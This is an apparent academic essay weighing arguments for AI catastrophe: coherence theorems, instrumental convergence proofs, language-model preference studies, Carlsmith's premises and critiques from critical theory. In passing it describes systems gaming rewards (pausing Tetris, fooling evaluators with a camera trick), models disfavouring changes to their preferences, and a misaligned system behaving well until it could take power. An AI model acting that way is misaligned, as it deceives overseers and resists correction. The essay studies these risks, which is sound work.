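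One commenter replied with a theorem that an agent has no circular preferences if it can put a price on every swap and cannot be money-pumped. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that ruling out circular preferences falls far short of showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics but not about whether anyone had been making a serious mistake.

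Completeness, the axiom that Horkheimer, Adorno and Crary have most reason to reject, may matter more for machines than for charities. Thornley has since proposed training AI agents to have a preferential gap between being switched off sooner and being switched off later. A chess robot with this gap would prefer winning four games before being switched off at noon to winning three, but would have no preference between either of these and winning ten before being switched off at midnight. He argues that such an agent would not give up even one win to delay being switched off, and if he is right, incommensurability would make AI agents safer.

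### Consistency and its costs

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, thinks the money pump for completeness may well succeed if the aim is only to model how a machine behaves. He rejects the coherence argument for other reasons, one being that nobody has found a money pump for the continuity axiom. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or anything smaller. This may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss.

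Bales also doubts that capable machines would make themselves perfectly consistent. Company boards often vote by majority, which can give a board circular preferences even if no member has them. Suppose Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, by two votes to one each time. Firms survive this, perhaps because it is hard to exploit a board's circular preferences through trades. The exploiter has to know the preferences and own whatever the board wants. Anyone with such advantages could also lie to the board or threaten it, and consistent preferences wouldn't protect it from either.

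Consistency also requires a lot of computation. A hundred yes-or-no facts can combine in about 10³⁰ ways, too many for any computer to score one at a time. A machine can use a simpler model of the world or approximate the right answer, but then it only approximates a maximiser.

His last objection applies even to a perfect maximiser. An observer can describe the fruit trader as consistent by saying that it likes bananas best at one o'clock, carrots best at two and apples best at three. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns a high score to doing exactly what the machine did. Knowing that a machine maximises expected utility therefore doesn't help anyone predict what it will do unless they also know something about its utility function. Omohundro's predictions follow much more easily if the robot wants to win as many games as possible, anywhere and for ever,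 than if it wants to win one game by a set time. The axioms don't imply that it has the first goal.

A modest claim survives, namely that pressure to perform well pushes AI systems some way towards consistency, mostly in situations they often meet. Grace (2021) defends a claim of this sort against the AI researcher Rohin Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The commenter who argued with Thornley thinks there are plausible reasons to expect goal-directed AI. Both agree that these reasons have to come from something other than coherence.

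### Whether power follows

Suppose a machine does maximise expected utility, but nobody knows its goal. It must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one outcome, and the right door leads to a room where it can choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, the machine has a 75% chance of going right. The core of the argument for instrumental convergence is therefore sound. Without knowing the machine's goal, an observer can predict that it will probably take the option that leaves it more choices.

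In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how far this reasoning extends. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three acts, she leans slightly towards those that leave less to chance. In one of his illustrations, the probabilities that she prefers each act are 38%, 33% and 29%. Over a series of choices, he finds that she is also biased towards keeping her desires and towards having more choices later.

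Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. Having more choices later is not the same as having power over people, and a disruptive agent might leave more to chance by surviving than by dying. He also separates two claims that Bostrom runs together: that power would be useful to Sia, and that it would be worth seeking. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but most don't try to become one because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Likewise, if all Sia wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, taking over the dairy industry would only delay her.

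Even the claim that rational agents are biased towards keeping their desires is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They say that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so the agent hasn't failed to take the means to any goal it still has.

Tarsney, who also questioned how well longtermists can predict the far future, is more sympathetic to the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he proves that power, on several definitions, is useful for most possible goals. He also proves that no such notion of power can rank every pair of options. For example, whether a bank or a newspaper would give someone more power depends on what she wants to do. In many situations, then, the thesis yields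 no prediction. It is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would get its favourite, whatever that was.

This result should worry people more than Gallow's, since Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind machines that could attain such power. But the result depends on the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility, and Tarsney says in a note that he is sceptical of the coherence arguments for this. He is also unsure how much weight to give the wider case for catastrophe, because aligning AI may not be hard. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines earlier mathematical results about power and, by Tarsney's account, finds that they give no strong support to fears of catastrophe.

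All of these proofs treat an unknown goal as a random one, but engineers train a system for particular tasks. Gallow concedes that such a system may be more likely to have those tasks as its goals than any others. That could make it safer than Sia, or more dangerous if the tasks reward acquiring money or control.

### The preferences of language models

Early writers on AI risk often pictured a machine with a utility function written into it. A footnote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) explains that the paper is about a future AI of this kind, not the systems of the day that learned by maximising reward. Engineers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, then adjusting them again to favour responses that people or automatic tests score highly. They do not write a utility function over states of the world into it. The score guides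 the training, but the trained model does not necessarily have a high score, or anything else, as a goal.

A model could still behave as if it had a utility function, and researchers can test for that. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They asked about each pair in both orders, to cancel out any habit of picking the first answer. They then looked for scores that would explain the choices. In their model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance of choosing x over y is

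P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average of 1 and y an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The scores fit larger models' choices better than smaller models'. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a circle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A). Random answers would produce circles a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-scoring option just over 60% of the time.

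This is good evidence that the stated preferences of large models are not random, but weaker evidence for Omohundro's predictions. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, although some capable models were exceptions. Their liking for other kinds of power was moderate and did not grow with size. However, larger models more strongly disliked futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, as Omohundro would expect. Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models resist being changed.

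One of their findings also counts against coherence. Larger models' choices between money now and money later fitted a hyperbolic curve better, as people's choices do. Suppose a model values a sum t months away at the sum divided by (1 + 0.1t). It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, which it values at $982. But it values $1,000 in twelve months at $455 and $1,080 in thirteen months at $470, so it prefers the later payment. It could therefore be money-pumped, because it would pay a dollar today to switch to the later payment and another dollar in a year to switch back. The larger models looked more open to this.

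The format of the questions may have produced some of the consistency. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so a model with a preferential gap had no way to express it. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but Thornley would test for completeness by improving one option slightly and seeing whether the answer changes. The most widely quoted result from Mazeika and colleagues, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, comes from curves fitted to these forced choices. If asked directly, the model may deny valuing lives differently.

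In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied the cultural values that language models express and found that small changes in how researchers present a question can greatly alter the results. In 2026, Alexander Hägele, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues found that the longer a model reasoned or acted on a task, the more its mistakes varied from one attempt to the next, whereas an agent steadily pursuing the wrong goal would tend to repeat the same mistakes. A model can thus have stable opinions without steadily pursuing any goal over a long task.

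### What a critic of Cold War rationality could add

A historian of decision theory might have noticed the missing axiom years before Thornley did. In his talk, Omohundro says that Aumann and others extended von Neumann's theorem in the early 1960s, but he leaves out the very axiom that Aumann had questioned. Similarly, Bales cites Melvin Hausner's work on utility without the continuity axiom, some of which Hausner published at RAND in 1953. Some writers on AI later treated these optional assumptions as laws that any capable mind would obey.

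A critic could also ask why the imagined machine behaves so much like the selfish rational actor of Cold War theory. The novelist Ted Chiang made a similar point in 2017, writing that when people in Silicon Valley imagine a superintelligence, they end up describing unrestrained capitalism. The question is a fair one about the examples, since Omohundro's robot is ruthless because he gave it a utility function that contains only chess. But he chose that function to show what could go wrong if designers were careless, and the source of his example doesn't affect whether real designers will be careless.

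Recht comes nearest to making such a criticism. In *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, Farrell quotes Recht's remark that "societies are not computer chips". Engineers can optimise a chip because they seal it off and control everything inside it. Farrell also quotes Herbert Simon, who thought designers of cities and economies should stop trying to maximise a utility function. Kyunghyun Cho's review of *The Irrational Decision* ends with Recht's line "Machines can make decisions. Only people can choose."

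Recht's doubts could strengthen Bales's point about computation. If optimisation works only where someone can state and measure the objective, then a machine acting in the wider world can't be the coherence argument's ideal maximiser, however capable it is. But in the arguments that Farrell and Cho report, Recht is judging what people can achieve with optimisation, not predicting what a machine would do. He doesn't discuss money pumps or instrumental convergence there, and neither do Crary, Gebru or Torres in the works that set out their main charges.

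Those who did take them up are mostly analytic philosophers, and several are close to effective altruism. Bales wrote his paper at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which Greaves founded to study longtermist questions, and he thanks Greaves, Tarsney and Thornley for their comments. These philosophers found the gaps in the argument by checking its premises, and any critic of Cold War rationality could have done the same.

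## Whether the case for AI risk needs expected-value reasoning

Researchers can argue that AI is dangerous without appealing to utility functions. The best-known attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he worked at Open Philanthropy. He says he is trying not to rely on models of "utility function maximization", so the gaps in the coherence argument barely weaken his case. He still needs the looser claim that agents who make plans will often find power useful.

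### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith writes about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans using a model of the world; and that model is good enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware", and gives a probability to each of six claims about them, assuming the earlier claims are true.

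| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
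| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Other researchers have built on his list of premises, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to them one by one.

He has doubts about every step. Companies might not need APS systems if collections of specialised programs can do the same work. He expects a fully safe system to be very hard to build, because developers select systems for their measured behaviour and don't directly control or understand their objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, so he gives premise 3 a probability of 40%. He expects warnings before any trillion-dollar disaster, though he also expects less responsible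 companies to continue anyway and others to follow for fear of being left behind. And $1 trillion in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than all of humanity being disempowered.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his numbers are rough. When he puts low and high estimates into the same argument, the result ranges from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. People also hesitate to call anything 95% likely, so a longer list of premises tends to produce a lower final probability. Someone who gave all six premises 80% would get 26%, while 90% for each would give 53%. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but he had adjusted the figures to agree with one another, so this isn't an independent check.

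### A probability is not an expected value

Carlsmith multiplies probabilities without assigning a value to any outcome, so his calculation doesn't produce an expected value, though it resembles the formula for one. Similarly, a traveller who thinks her train has a 30% chance of being late, and that a late train would give her a 50% chance of missing her flight, can work out that she has a 15% chance of missing it because of a late train. She can do this without deciding how bad that would be or what she would pay to prevent it.

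The first five premises don't mention future generations. The sixth does so indirectly, because Carlsmith follows Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically have. He invites readers to substitute their own definition, and the premise hardly affects the overall probability. Without it, Carlsmith's estimates imply a 5.4% chance that nearly everyone will have lost power to machines by 2070. Someone who didn't care about anyone born after her death could still object to that outcome. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers expect to live to see whether he was right.

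He accepts that sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, and that some of them may deserve moral concern, but he doesn't want people to lose control before they understand the choice and can make it for themselves. This worry doesn't rest mainly on numbers either. Critical theorists should find it familiar, since they have long cared about whether people govern their own lives.

Carlsmith also stops before the step where effective altruists usually use expected value. He says he is not discussing which interventions would reduce the risk or how they compare with work on other problems. Even if he is right that AI is dangerous, it doesn't follow that a foundation should fund AI safety before bednets.

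### Yudkowsky on tiny probabilities

Many people suspect that arguments about AI risk are a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky named a modern version of the wager, "Pascal's mugging", in 2007. A stranger says he runs our world as a simulation and will save a googolplex of people (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) if you give him five dollars. He can promise to save enough people to outweigh any doubts about his story, even if we treat elaborate stories as unlikely. The usual way to make that precise is to assign a story a lower probability the longer its shortest full description is, and a googolplex takes very little space to describe.

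Yudkowsky meant Pascal's mugging as a puzzle about decision theory. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he regrets coining the phrase, because people had begun to use it against any charity with high stakes. He says Pascal's wager fails because its probability is low, and high stakes don't make a probability low. In online discussion, he has rejected all arguments for work on existential risk that multiply a tiny probability by a huge impact. He has also said there that he is usually happy to ignore a one-off probability of 0.1%, which is the lowest chance of AI catastrophe that Greaves and MacAskill assume.

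In the same essay he also writes that "the whole vast intergalactic future" depends on what people do now, but his point is that someone who thinks the danger is likely doesn't need to consider that future to take the danger seriously.

People who work on AI safety tend to think the danger is likely. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that some of them, when asked how probable human extinction was in the next decade, answered 10%, 20%, 50% and occasionally 99%, but never one in a sextillion. Most of these people chose the field because they were worried, and Carlsmith admits that his own friends and colleagues are heavily selected in the same way. The answers refute the claim that such people privately rely on minuscule probabilities, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the danger is.

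A better objection is that one person can make very little difference. Suppose the risk is 10% and a $10 billion programme would halve it. A donor who gives $100 pays for a hundred-millionth of the programme, so her chance of averting the catastrophe is about one in two billion. Yudkowsky answers that any large effort which either succeeds or fails will divide into individual chances this small, and that the reasoning would be Pascalian only if the whole effort had a tiny chance of working. This is a good answer for a government, which could pay for the whole programme, and a reasonable one for a donor who thinks of herself as one of many, as voters do. It does not answer someone who thinks even the full $10 billion would barely reduce the risk.

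### Arguments without a sum

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) relies even less on expected-value reasoning. It argues that sufficiently intelligent AI systems will develop goals of their own, that these goals will bring them into conflict with people, and that people will lose. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI rather than an unlikely accident. Someone who accepts this can oppose building such systems without estimating how many people might live over the next billion years, just as someone who believes a bridge will collapse can stay off it without estimating how many people might have crossed it.

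At Carlsmith's 5%, the decision is less obvious, but expected value is still not the only way to make it. If a company were about to start a chemical process with a 5% chance of killing everyone in a nearby town, the townspeople could object that the company has no right to gamble with their lives without their consent, even if its products would save more people elsewhere. Their objection depends on the probability, since nobody would make it about a one-in-a-trillion risk, but they don't need to multiply that probability by the number of inhabitants and subtract the result from the benefits.

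This argument has its own difficulty, since every driver puts pedestrians at some small risk without asking them, and the townspeople have to say which risks are acceptable to impose without consent. Still, someone who agreed with everything in Crary's two essays could make the same argument against AI companies.

### Counting only people alive now

A donor deciding between AI safety and bednets needs some way to compare them, and expected value is the obvious candidate. She can use it without being a longtermist by counting only people now alive. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, the money saves 80,000 lives in expectation. That is 0.008 lives per $100, about a third of what bednets save.

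If Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe replaces Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% and everything else stays the same, each $100 saves 0.4 lives, sixteen times as many as bednets. The two causes save equally many lives per dollar when the risk is about 0.3%. So only someone who puts the risk below that needs to count future generations to justify putting AI first. Using the 5% figure this way is generous to AI spending, because Carlsmith's catastrophe is a loss of power that some people might survive, and because the calculation keeps Greaves and MacAskill's unsupported guess that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk.

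Shulman and Thornley, who also criticised the coherence theorems, make a fuller argument of this kind in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They think the usual longtermist argument proves too much. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should be willing to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk. It should perhaps also keep people in sealed underground colonies, trained to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not accept this, so Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit rules that American agencies already use.

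These rules depend on the "value of a statistical life". If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. An official can use that figure to judge a road barrier or a pollution limit. At $10 million a life, cutting the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for each of 330 million Americans would save 330,000 lives in expectation and be worth $3.3 trillion.

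Shulman and Thornley's own calculation is more careful. They consider a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and expect it to cost less than $400 billion.

1. They assume that it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least five billion people, by 0.1 percentage points.
2. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9, so her risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
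3. Over 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million a life, the lowest official figure they use, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the government pays at once, gets the benefit only after ten years and discounts it by 7% a year, the programme is worth $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, measured in years of life, would go to Americans already alive. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a 0.5-point cut in risk, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

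The first step is the weak one. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, a risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, the programme stops being worthwhile if the reduction is less than about 0.06 points, and they have no trial or historical record that could distinguish 0.06 from 0.1. They call one in a thousand a low bar, and perhaps it is, but they can't show that the programme would clear it.

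Shulman and Thornley have better evidence for the pandemic part of the programme. A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 occurs about once a century, and one estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost. Nobody can make the same calculation for AI, and Shulman and Thornley call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three. But they expect work on AI safety and governance to cost at most $10 billion of the total. By their most cautious method, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe over the decade by 1 in 65,000.

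Leaving out longtermism thus removes the astronomical numbers and the disputes about population ethics, but not the guess about what the money can achieve. Horkheimer and Adorno's complaint about common measures also still applies, since dollars are now the measure for everything. Measuring in dollars even adds a new problem, because poor people can't pay as much as rich people to avoid the same risk. A government that used this method in Malawi would therefore put a much lower price on each life, whereas effective altruists count a child in Malawi and a child in Oxford equally.

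### The Cold War price of a life

Readers who dislike RAND may not find this argument any better, because its method, the value of statistical life, has roots there. The economist Spencer Banzhaf traces this history in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life* (2014). RAND's analysts tried to avoid valuing the lives of aircrew in their first plan for bombing the Soviet Union, but the Air Force insisted that they address the question. Nearly twenty years later Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist who had worked with RAND, suggested valuing small changes in risk instead of lives, and gave the measure its name.

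This is a much more direct historical link than anyone has found between RAND and longtermism, and it doesn't involve Parfit or Sidgwick. A critic who objects to AI risk arguments because of their Cold War origins should therefore object more strongly to the version that agencies use for car safety than to Bostrom's. She could do so consistently, but she would also have to reject much ordinary regulation, including many rules that protect workers and limit pollution.

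### Evidence from existing systems

Carlsmith wrote before ChatGPT existed, and later assessments have considered more capable systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged that current systems could not yet escape human control in a lasting way but were getting better at the relevant skills. It also said that experts disagree widely about how likely such an escape is.

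Developers have seen small versions of the problem for years, and Shulman and Thornley list several. One program paused a game of Tetris forever so that it could not lose. Another used a camera trick to make human evaluators believe that a robot hand was completing its task. In a third case, researchers trained a model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right of the stage. When they moved the coin, the model still navigated well, but it ignored the coin and went as far right as it could.

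These cases make premise 3 somewhat more believable, because they show that a system can do well in training without having the goal its developers wanted. They are much weaker evidence for premises 4 and 5. None of these systems sought power over people, and their developers could switch them off or change what they were rewarded for. Shulman and Thornley expect correcting systems to become harder as they understand more of the wider world. Carlsmith thinks more serious failures might lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, which could be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Someone can weigh these arguments without having an opinion about the value of 10¹⁶ future lives.

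### Critics who dispute the forecast

Some critics dispute the premises. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. They expect AI to spread slowly because organisations change slowly and because people demand proof of reliability before they trust a machine with important tasks. They also distinguish a system's capabilities from its power. However capable a system is, people decide what to connect it to, and a company that finds it untrustworthy in minor tasks won't put it in charge of major ones.

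If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, premises 4 and 5 are much less likely than Carlsmith thought, and premise 3 matters less, because safety would depend on the controls around a system as well as its goals. They also reject basing policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe, since nobody can derive those probabilities from past frequencies or a well-tested theory. They prefer policies that make society resilient across many possible futures. So they reject both Carlsmith's numbers and Shulman and Thornley's method, but unlike most of the critics in earlier sections, they offer a rival account of what will happen.

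Carlsmith's main reply would be that, under competition, a cautious company may lose customers to one that hands over control to AI sooner. He also warns that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well until it no longer needed to, so its good record on minor tasks would be poor evidence that a company could trust it with major ones.

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book similarly calls their central thesis unproven because they have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The first two questions are close to Carlsmith's premises 3 and 5. The third concerns warnings and corrections that might come in time, which affect premises 4 and 5.

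### Which objections reach which premises

The table lists the main objections alongside Carlsmith's premises. "Ranking" means putting AI ahead of other causes, a further step that Carlsmith does not take.

| Critic | Objection | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Horkheimer and Adorno | People who use a common measure lose sight of what it cannot record | Ranking |
| Crary, on longtermism | Totals of future wellbeing are empty | Premise 6, if its definition relies on such totals; ranking |
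| Crary, on language models | They lack the agency to improve themselves | Premise 1 |
| Gebru and Torres, on history | The pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics | No premise |
| Gebru and Torres, on engineering | Nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose | Premises 3 and 4, which it supports |
| Recht | Optimisation works only where people can define success | Premise 1, if the limit also applies to machines |
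| Thorstad | Later dangers shrink the expected future | Ranking, if it relies on future lives |
| Thornley and Bales | Capable agents need not maximise expected utility | Premises 3 and 4, slightly |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | People will adopt AI slowly and keep control of it | Premises 3, 4 and 5 |
| Lawfare | Alignment may be easier, and takeover harder, than doomers think | Premises 3, 4 and 5 |

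Most of the objections that draw on critical theory apply to the ranking. Crary's remark about agency is an exception, but it applies to premise 1 only if planning requires agency in her demanding sense. Carlsmith requires only that a system make and carry out plans in pursuit of an objective.

The critics' own beliefs about capitalism support two of the premises. Premise 2 is that companies will have strong incentives to build powerful systems. Premise 4 depends on some of them deploying these systems despite the danger, because rivals are doing the same and other people will suffer most of the harm. Carlsmith is pessimistic about cooperation between countries and gives climate change as his example. Crary blames the climate crisis on an economic system that rewards people for harming others. If she is right about oil companies, she has a reason to expect AI companies to be reckless too,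 and so to give premise 4 a probability above 65%.

Gebru and Torres think that companies are racing to build systems nobody can test, in the service of a utopia that most people never asked for. Carlsmith could also use this argument, almost unchanged, to support his second, third and fourth premises. Gebru and Torres deny that the people who warn about catastrophe can be trusted to prevent it, but his premises don't include the claim that they can.

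### What gets studied

The critics can reply that this ignores where the argument came from. Crary observes that longtermist organisations have acted on their priorities by funding research on misaligned AI and engineered pathogens. On her view, longtermism matters even where nobody cites it, because it has already determined which dangers receive careful study.

Carlsmith, for example, wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, where his job was to work on existential risk. He thanks Nick Beckstead, whose dissertation was an early defence of what became longtermism, for guidance and support throughout. None of this makes the six premises less likely to be true. But a funder that cared about the far future paid a capable philosopher to spend months on AI risk, and it might not have paid him to study how automated welfare decisions affect poor families.

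Longtermist priorities also show in the choice of what to estimate. Carlsmith asks for the probability that nearly everyone will *permanently* lose power. A trillion dollars of damage is an intermediate step in his argument, and his estimates imply a 13.5% chance of it, much higher than the figure people quote. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They point out that their programme would also prevent smaller disasters, but they leave these out of the calculation. Someone who worried mainly about people now alive might have begun with the smaller disasters, since they are more probable and there is more evidence about them.

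This reply fairly describes how attention gets distributed, but it doesn't justify dismissing the danger. If Crary accepted even half of Carlsmith's estimate, she would believe that people had a one-in-forty chance of losing control of their societies within her students' lifetimes. She would then have to decide how to divide a public budget between preventing this and addressing climate change, and she already ranks the two when she objects to longtermists putting AI first. She could refuse to score them on one scale and ask the people affected to decide instead, but they would still want to know how likely each danger was and how bad it would be.

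## The charge of technocracy: who decides about catastrophic risk

The charge of technocracy is that the wrong people are making the decision, even if their calculations are sound. It is separate from the charge of instrumental reason. Suppose an engineer works out that a dam would save 300 people from drowning over the next decade but force 2,000 people out of a valley. Even if she has thought hard about everything Horkheimer accuses calculators of forgetting, including the graves in the valley and what the government already owes the families there, the villagers can still object that nobody asked them. Conversely, a critic of technocracy would have no complaint if a town voted, after a long and fair debate, to spend its whole budget on whatever saves the most lives per pound, though Horkheimer would have disliked the result.

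Jürgen Habermas gave the charge of technocracy its best-known form in *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968). He separated technical questions, about how to achieve a given result, from practical questions, about how people should live together. Engineers can answer technical questions by testing, but people can answer practical ones only by giving each other reasons, as equals. Habermas thought modern governments were presenting practical questions, such as whether to flood a valley, as technical ones, so that citizens came to regard them as somebody else's job.

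Applied to existential risk, the argument has four premises.

1. How much risk to accept, for what benefit and at whose cost, is a practical question.
2. The people who will bear the risk should settle that question together, and being good at estimating risks gives nobody the right to settle it for them.
3. Researchers who rank dangers by expected value answer the question inside their calculations, where outsiders mistake the answer for a measurement.
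4. These researchers and their funders have enough influence to put their answers into effect.

If all four hold, a small group is deciding for everyone else. Many longtermists would accept the first two in some form, so most of the dispute is about the other two.

### Values inside the definitions

The fullest case for premise 3 came from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, first circulated their paper in 2021 and later revised it as a book chapter, *Democratising Risk* (2024). They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They admit that not every work of this kind supports the whole approach, but say that the most widely read ones contain a good deal of it. In May 2021 Bostrom's two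 main papers on existential risk together had 1,046 citations, while one of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24.

Cremer and Kemp argue that hardly anyone outside the field shares these beliefs. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, and total utilitarians are a small part of that group. A 2007 survey of a transhumanist association found that 90% of respondents were men. This evidence is thin, since neither survey sampled the general public. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular belief may be true, but they argue that it's risky to let one unusual set of values guide decisions for a whole species.

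The critics' complaint about definitions is stronger. Suppose everyone agrees that a permanent ban on advanced AI would lower the chance of human extinction by two percentage points. They also agree that it would raise by ten points the chance that technology stops advancing for good, while people live decently on a healthy planet for a billion years. Bostrom's definition counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so by that definition the ban raises existential risk by eight points. Someone content with the stagnant future would say the ban lowers the risk by two points. More research couldn't settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the same probabilities and differ only over whether stagnation is a catastrophe. The claim that the ban would raise existential risk by eight points therefore depends on a value judgment, even though it sounds like a research finding.

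Toby Ord tries to avoid this by defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and leaving "potential" open. He wants people to make the world safe first and then work out together what that potential is, a process he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. Ord can answer that extinction would destroy it on almost any view. Cremer and Kemp accept this about extinction but think people agree on little beyond that.

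"Democratising Risk" proposes that some researchers study how likely global catastrophes and human extinction are, while others study whether extinction is bad and which futures are good. Carlsmith's argument about AI fits this division quite well, since only its sixth premise depends on a view about value.

Cremer and Kemp also object to expected value itself. They say that longtermists apply it where probabilities are least certain, and that the resulting numbers lend scientific authority to personal intuitions. This can happen, but publishing a number also makes it easier to dispute. Cremer and Kemp credit Bostrom with stating his transhumanist values openly, because readers can reject values they can see. Readers can check his calculations for the same reason. Thorstad could show what Bostrom had assumed because Bostrom had written it down, whereas a minister who hears only that experts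 are gravely worried has nothing to check. So premise 3 is true of researchers who leave their values unstated, as some do, but they could state them and still calculate expected value.

### Dangerous precautions

Attempts to prevent a catastrophe can also cause one. Cremer and Kemp call this "response risk" and think the field neglects it. Governments that take emergency powers in a crisis often keep them. The threat of sudden nuclear war, for example, led the United States to let one person, the president, order a launch. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even allowing for how severe the disasters were. (That could partly be because badly run states rely more on such powers.)

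Cremer and Kemp worry most about a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considers technologies that would let a few people destroy civilisation. One remedy he describes would require everyone to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while "freedom officers" watched the recordings. Bostrom adds that in some scenarios the system would have to be in place before anyone invents the technology. Cremer and Kemp fear that aspiring autocrats could use ideas like these to justify undermining democratic institutions.

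In principle an expected-value calculation covers response risk, because it counts the harm a precaution might do, weighted by its probability. But when enough future lives are at stake, a tiny reduction in extinction risk can outweigh that harm. Suppose a surveillance system has a 30% chance of leading to a tyranny that kills 100 million people before it falls, an expected loss of 30 million lives. Suppose it also lowers the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, that saves 100 million lives in expectation, so the calculation favours the system. Greaves and MacAskill could appeal to their constraint against atrocities, but the protection from tyranny would then come from that constraint rather than from the calculation.

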